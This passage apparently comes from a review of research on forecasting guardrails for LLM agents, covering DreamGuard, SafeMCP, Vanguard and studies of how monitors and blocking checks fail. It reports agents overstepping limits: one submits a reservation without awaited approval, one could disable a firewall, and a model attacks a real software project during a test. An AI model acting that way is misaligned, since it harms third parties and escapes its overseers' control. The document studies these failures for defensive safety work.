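*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts consequences as latent states instead of long written text. A language model only converts text into numbers, and a small recurrent network uses them to update a fixed-size latent state at every step. The network then predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. From that prediction, one harm predictor estimates whether the action is harmful in itself, and another estimates whether harm is building up.

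For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared workspace and then create a public link to the workspace. Each action looks routine, but together they leak the file.

To train the second predictor, Lin and colleagues give the harmful step and the one before it a target of 1. The target is 0.51 two steps before the harm, 0.26 three steps before and zero earlier than that. While the agent works, DreamGuard keeps two running averages of this predictor's estimates and combines them with the estimate of immediate harm. Leaving out the weights, the rule is:

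**combined risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)**

If the immediate risk is 0.3 and both averages are 0.4, the combined risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.75. Several weak signals together can therefore stop an action that none would have stopped alone.

On SafetyDrift, its training benchmark, DreamGuard flagged 96.3 per cent of unsafe test runs and 3.7 per cent of safe ones. It usually intervened several steps before the first harmful action. The test set was apparently small, since all the reported rates are multiples of 1/27. On three other benchmarks, DreamGuard flagged 74 to 77 per cent of unsafe runs and 10 to 29 per cent of safe ones. Even with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, most alarms would be false wherever harmful runs are rare.

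A check by Lin and colleagues' system took about 0.025 seconds on average, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred. In the same tests, SafePred flagged only 15 to 38 per cent of unsafe runs, far fewer than its own results might suggest. The tests used recorded runs, so SafePred's advice could not change what the agent did next, and Lin and colleagues were comparing it with their own system.

They also ran a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, using 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases.

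| Guardrail | Unsafe cases handled safely | Harmless cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 94.2% |
| SafePred | 41.7% | 67.3% |
| TS-Guard (does not forecast) | 66.7% | 90.4% |
| DreamGuard | 72.9% | 90.4% |

DreamGuard's lead over TS-Guard amounts to three cases, so most of the protection in this test was available without a forecast.

### Removing dangerous tools in advance

SafePred and DreamGuard check an action after the agent proposes it. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the tools the agent can choose from. Its guardrail runs on a server that supplies tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software and data.

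When the agent calls a tool, SafeMCP predicts the state that will follow and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. A critical state is still safe, but some action available there could cause a catastrophe. SafeMCP blocks the call if the predicted state is unsafe. Otherwise, it allows the call and removes any tool that could cause irreversible harm before the agent sees its next list of tools.

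Suppose an agent with administrator access needs a network connection that the firewall blocks. The agent may turn off the firewall if it has a tool for doing so. If SafeMCP has removed that tool, the agent can still finish its task by opening the one port it needs.

This is a preemptive shield with a learned model in place of a written one. The ideal list of allowed actions is:

**Φ\* = { a : P(next state is unsafe | s, a) = 0 }**

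Wang and colleagues count a state as unsafe if it is a catastrophe or if every available action leads to one with certainty. They argue that every other state therefore has at least one action with zero risk. This holds if each action has only one possible result. Otherwise, the ideal list of safe actions can be empty, as it can for a shield that allows no risk. The learned filter may still leave some tools available, but the argument does not guarantee that any of them is safe.

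Wang and colleagues report that SafeMCP reduced risk on three benchmarks while the agents remained useful. Its protection depends on the forecast, because a tool stays on the list if the model wrongly predicts that it is harmless.

### Training forecasts to support a decision

A forecast can be accurate without being useful for safety. It might correctly list the next five files an agent will open and leave out the one that contains private data. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, therefore train one model both to forecast and to judge, and reward each forecast partly for the judgements it leads to:

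**forecast reward = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness**

Similarity measures how well the forecast matches what happened next in the training example. Usefulness is the average score of several safety judgements that the model makes after reading the forecast. With λ at 0.5, which worked best, a forecast with similarity 0.9 and usefulness 0.5 scores 0.70, while one with similarity 0.7 and usefulness 0.95 scores 0.825.

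The finished guardrail, Vanguard, was trained on about 75,000 examples from simulated tasks, labelled by another language model, GPT-5.5. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, an agent sets up graphics software that works only with the installed driver, then later plans to install a newer driver for a different task. The guardrail has to connect the two tasks to predict that the update will break the earlier work.

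In their tests on four benchmarks, attacks succeeded or other harm occurred in an average of 7.1 per cent of cases with Vanguard, 23.0 per cent across six other defences and 39.7 per cent with no defence. The table shows results on LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents plan long computer tasks safely, and on the harmless tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

| Guardrail | Harmful outcomes on LPS-Bench | Harmless tasks completed on AgentDojo |
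|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, the best alternative on LPS-Bench | 32.3% | 58.8% |
| Vanguard | 7.5% | 68.0% |
| Vanguard, no forecast when judging | 16.3% | 55.7% |
| Vanguard, true future supplied | 5.3% | 68.0% |
| Vanguard, forecasts rewarded only for similarity | 19.5% | 35.1% |

Harmful outcomes more than doubled without the forecast. But replacing the forecast with the true future lowered their rate only from 7.5 to 5.3 per cent, so most of the remaining failures seem to come from errors in judging the future rather than in predicting it.

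### Where the protection can be lost

A forecast prevents harm only if the agent obtains one, the forecast contains the danger and the agent then acts differently. Suppose an agent consults a world model before 40 per cent of its dangerous actions. The world model recognises 70 per cent of the dangers it is asked about, and the agent switches to a safe action after 20 per cent of the warnings. The share of dangerous actions prevented is:

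**0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 5.6 per cent**

| Improvement | Dangerous actions prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| The world model recognises every danger | 8% |
| The agent must consult it before every action | 14% |
| The agent must consult it, and the system blocks every action it flags | 70% |

These invented figures illustrate why a much better world model may hardly improve safety by itself. Blocking improves safety the most here because it does not depend on the agent's response, but it also blocks an action at every false alarm.

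### Agents that rarely forecast or gain little from it

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that process images and text on four kinds of task, including navigation, moving objects with a robot arm and a box-pushing puzzle. They gave the models a simulator that exactly copied the environment, so an agent could try an action and see its true result, with no forecasting error, before committing to it.

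The table gives average success rates. The last column shows the share of tasks in which the agent used the simulator at least once when it had the choice.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
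| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, and only by one or two points. GPT-5's score rose more on some tasks, from 77 to 89 per cent on a frozen lake with holes to avoid and from 6 to 14 per cent on the box puzzle. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its score fell the most.

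When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average success on every kind of task fell even further below that of agents without a simulator. Agents that called the simulator more often also did worse. The extra calls may not have caused the worse results, because an agent that is already confused has more reason to call the simulator again.

Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and GPT-4o used it for 0.2 per cent of questions. Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15 per cent of the predictions across the study. Some agents kept replanning without making progress, and others misread the simulated result.

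Agents often simulated only the action they already favoured and mistakenly treated a plausible result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several alternatives and comparing them. In the Python example, the agent would compare changing the base version with creating a virtual environment, instead of only checking whether the project runs after the change.

The tests measured task success, not safety, and most of the models are now old. Still, the tests show that an agent can do worse at a task with perfectly accurate forecasts of its next action's consequences than without them. The GPT-5 results suggest that this problem may shrink as models improve, but the gains are too small to show a trend.

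### Advice compared with a power to block

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026) tested newer agents and measured safety directly. It compared agents that had no world model, agents that could consult one if they chose, and agents that had to pass a check before acting. In the last group, the system blocked any action whose predicted risk was too high and asked the agent for another. The forecasts followed SafePred's method, and each agent's language model also served as its world model.

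The study tested agents in HarnessAudit, where they do digital work under limits on which tools, files and information they may use, and in IS-Bench, where they do simulated household tasks. The cells below list results with no forecast, with optional forecasts and with compulsory checks, in that order.

| Agent | Digital work: safety score | Digital work: completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
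|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

Compulsory checks raised the safety scores of all four agents in digital work by 2.7 to 10.1 points. GLM-5.3-Flash had the largest gain in safety but also the largest drop in task completion. Optional forecasts had no consistent effect. In the household tasks, compulsory checks clearly helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash.

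Small differences in these results may be due to chance. In a household task, GPT-5.6-Terra never used the optional world model, yet its safe completion rate was 5.5 points lower than without one. Having the option may have affected its behaviour, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference.

Agents made little use of the optional forecasts, consulting the world model in 25 to 47 per cent of digital tasks and at most 16 per cent of household tasks. In digital tasks, agents changed their next proposed action after about nine in ten consultations. However, unsafe choices became safe at a recorded rate of only 0 to 20 per cent, depending on the agent.

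With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, optional forecasts still lowered the safety score by 5 to 6 points when a different world model was used, either Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Compulsory checks raised the score by about 3 to 4 points with these world models.

Compulsory checks also used more tokens than running without forecasts, 6.31 times as many in digital work and 3.15 times as many in household tasks. Each blocked action adds to the total because the agent has to propose a replacement, which the world model then has to check.

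### Forecasts that miss the danger

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* also tested seven models purely as predictors. Each received part of a recorded run and a proposed action, then predicted whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. The longest forecasts reached the sixth action in digital work and the third in household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

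Several models had much lower recall for later actions than for the proposed one. Even so, their overall accuracy sometimes stayed fairly steady because most actions were harmless. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept a comparatively stable recall when it judged the later action directly.

Simulating all the intermediate steps did not reliably help. For the sixth action in digital work, Qwen3.5-27B had higher accuracy but lower recall when it simulated them than when it answered directly. Access to the full safety rules improved recall in some cases, so part of the difficulty was knowing what counted as a violation.

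To forecast a later action, a model must also predict the agent's actions in between, much as the Diplomacy models had to predict the other players' orders. The recorded run shows only one possible future, so a forecast marked as a miss may describe another path the agent could have taken. A guardrail may need to predict only whether the proposed action makes later harm likely, not the exact step at which the harm will occur.

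One household case shows how a guardrail can correctly block an action and then allow it when the danger remains. An agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so it again proposed pouring the water. This time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

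A mistaken forecast can also give false reassurance. In a digital task, an agent consulted the world model before filing a compliance report because it had identified the filing as irreversible. The world model predicted zero risk and the agent filed the report, which the benchmark marked as a breach of its access rules.

### Correct forecasts that do not change the action

The same study tested whether agents use a forecast's content by altering the feedback in the version with compulsory checks. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B in digital work.

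| Feedback | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts or checks | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Forecast reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial in a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* concludes that safety gains can survive corrupted forecasts. However, when the researchers replaced the explanation with unrelated text, they kept the verdict on whether the action was risky, so the system could still block it. The result suggests that blocking risky actions made the agent safer and that the explanation mainly helped it find another way to finish its task. It does not show that the safety gains would survive wrong verdicts.

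Reversing the forecast did change the verdict, and the system then tended to block harmless actions and allow risky ones. Its safety score was still the highest in the table, probably because the agent got very little done and so had few chances to break a rule. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, reversed forecasts produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. A safety score therefore means little without the completion score.

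The trials in a copy of the environment replaced the forecast with the action's actual result. This raised the safety score of Gemini-3.7-Flash from 72.2 with normal forecasts to 82.4, but made almost no difference to Qwen3.5-27B or GLM-5.3-Flash. Ignored warnings may not explain all the remaining violations, because each trial covered only one action and the safety checks available at that moment, and could miss harm that appeared only after further steps.

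In a clearer example, an agent without a world model was arranging a group reservation. In its recorded reasoning, it recognised on its own that checking with the provider first would be safer. It chose the faster option instead, authorising and submitting the reservation while its question to the provider was still unanswered.

The UK AI Security Institute found a more serious gap between judgement and action. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When asked separately, the model often judged that an attack would be harmful, but telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

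Those judgements show that the model could recognise the harm, and that a plain statement about the victim was not enough to stop it. They do not prove that it considered the harm while attacking, because the model gave them in answer to separate questions. Advice from a world model could also fail to stop an agent, since the agent decides whether to follow it. A guardrail outside the agent, such as the one planned for Scientist AI, could use the same judgement to block the action.
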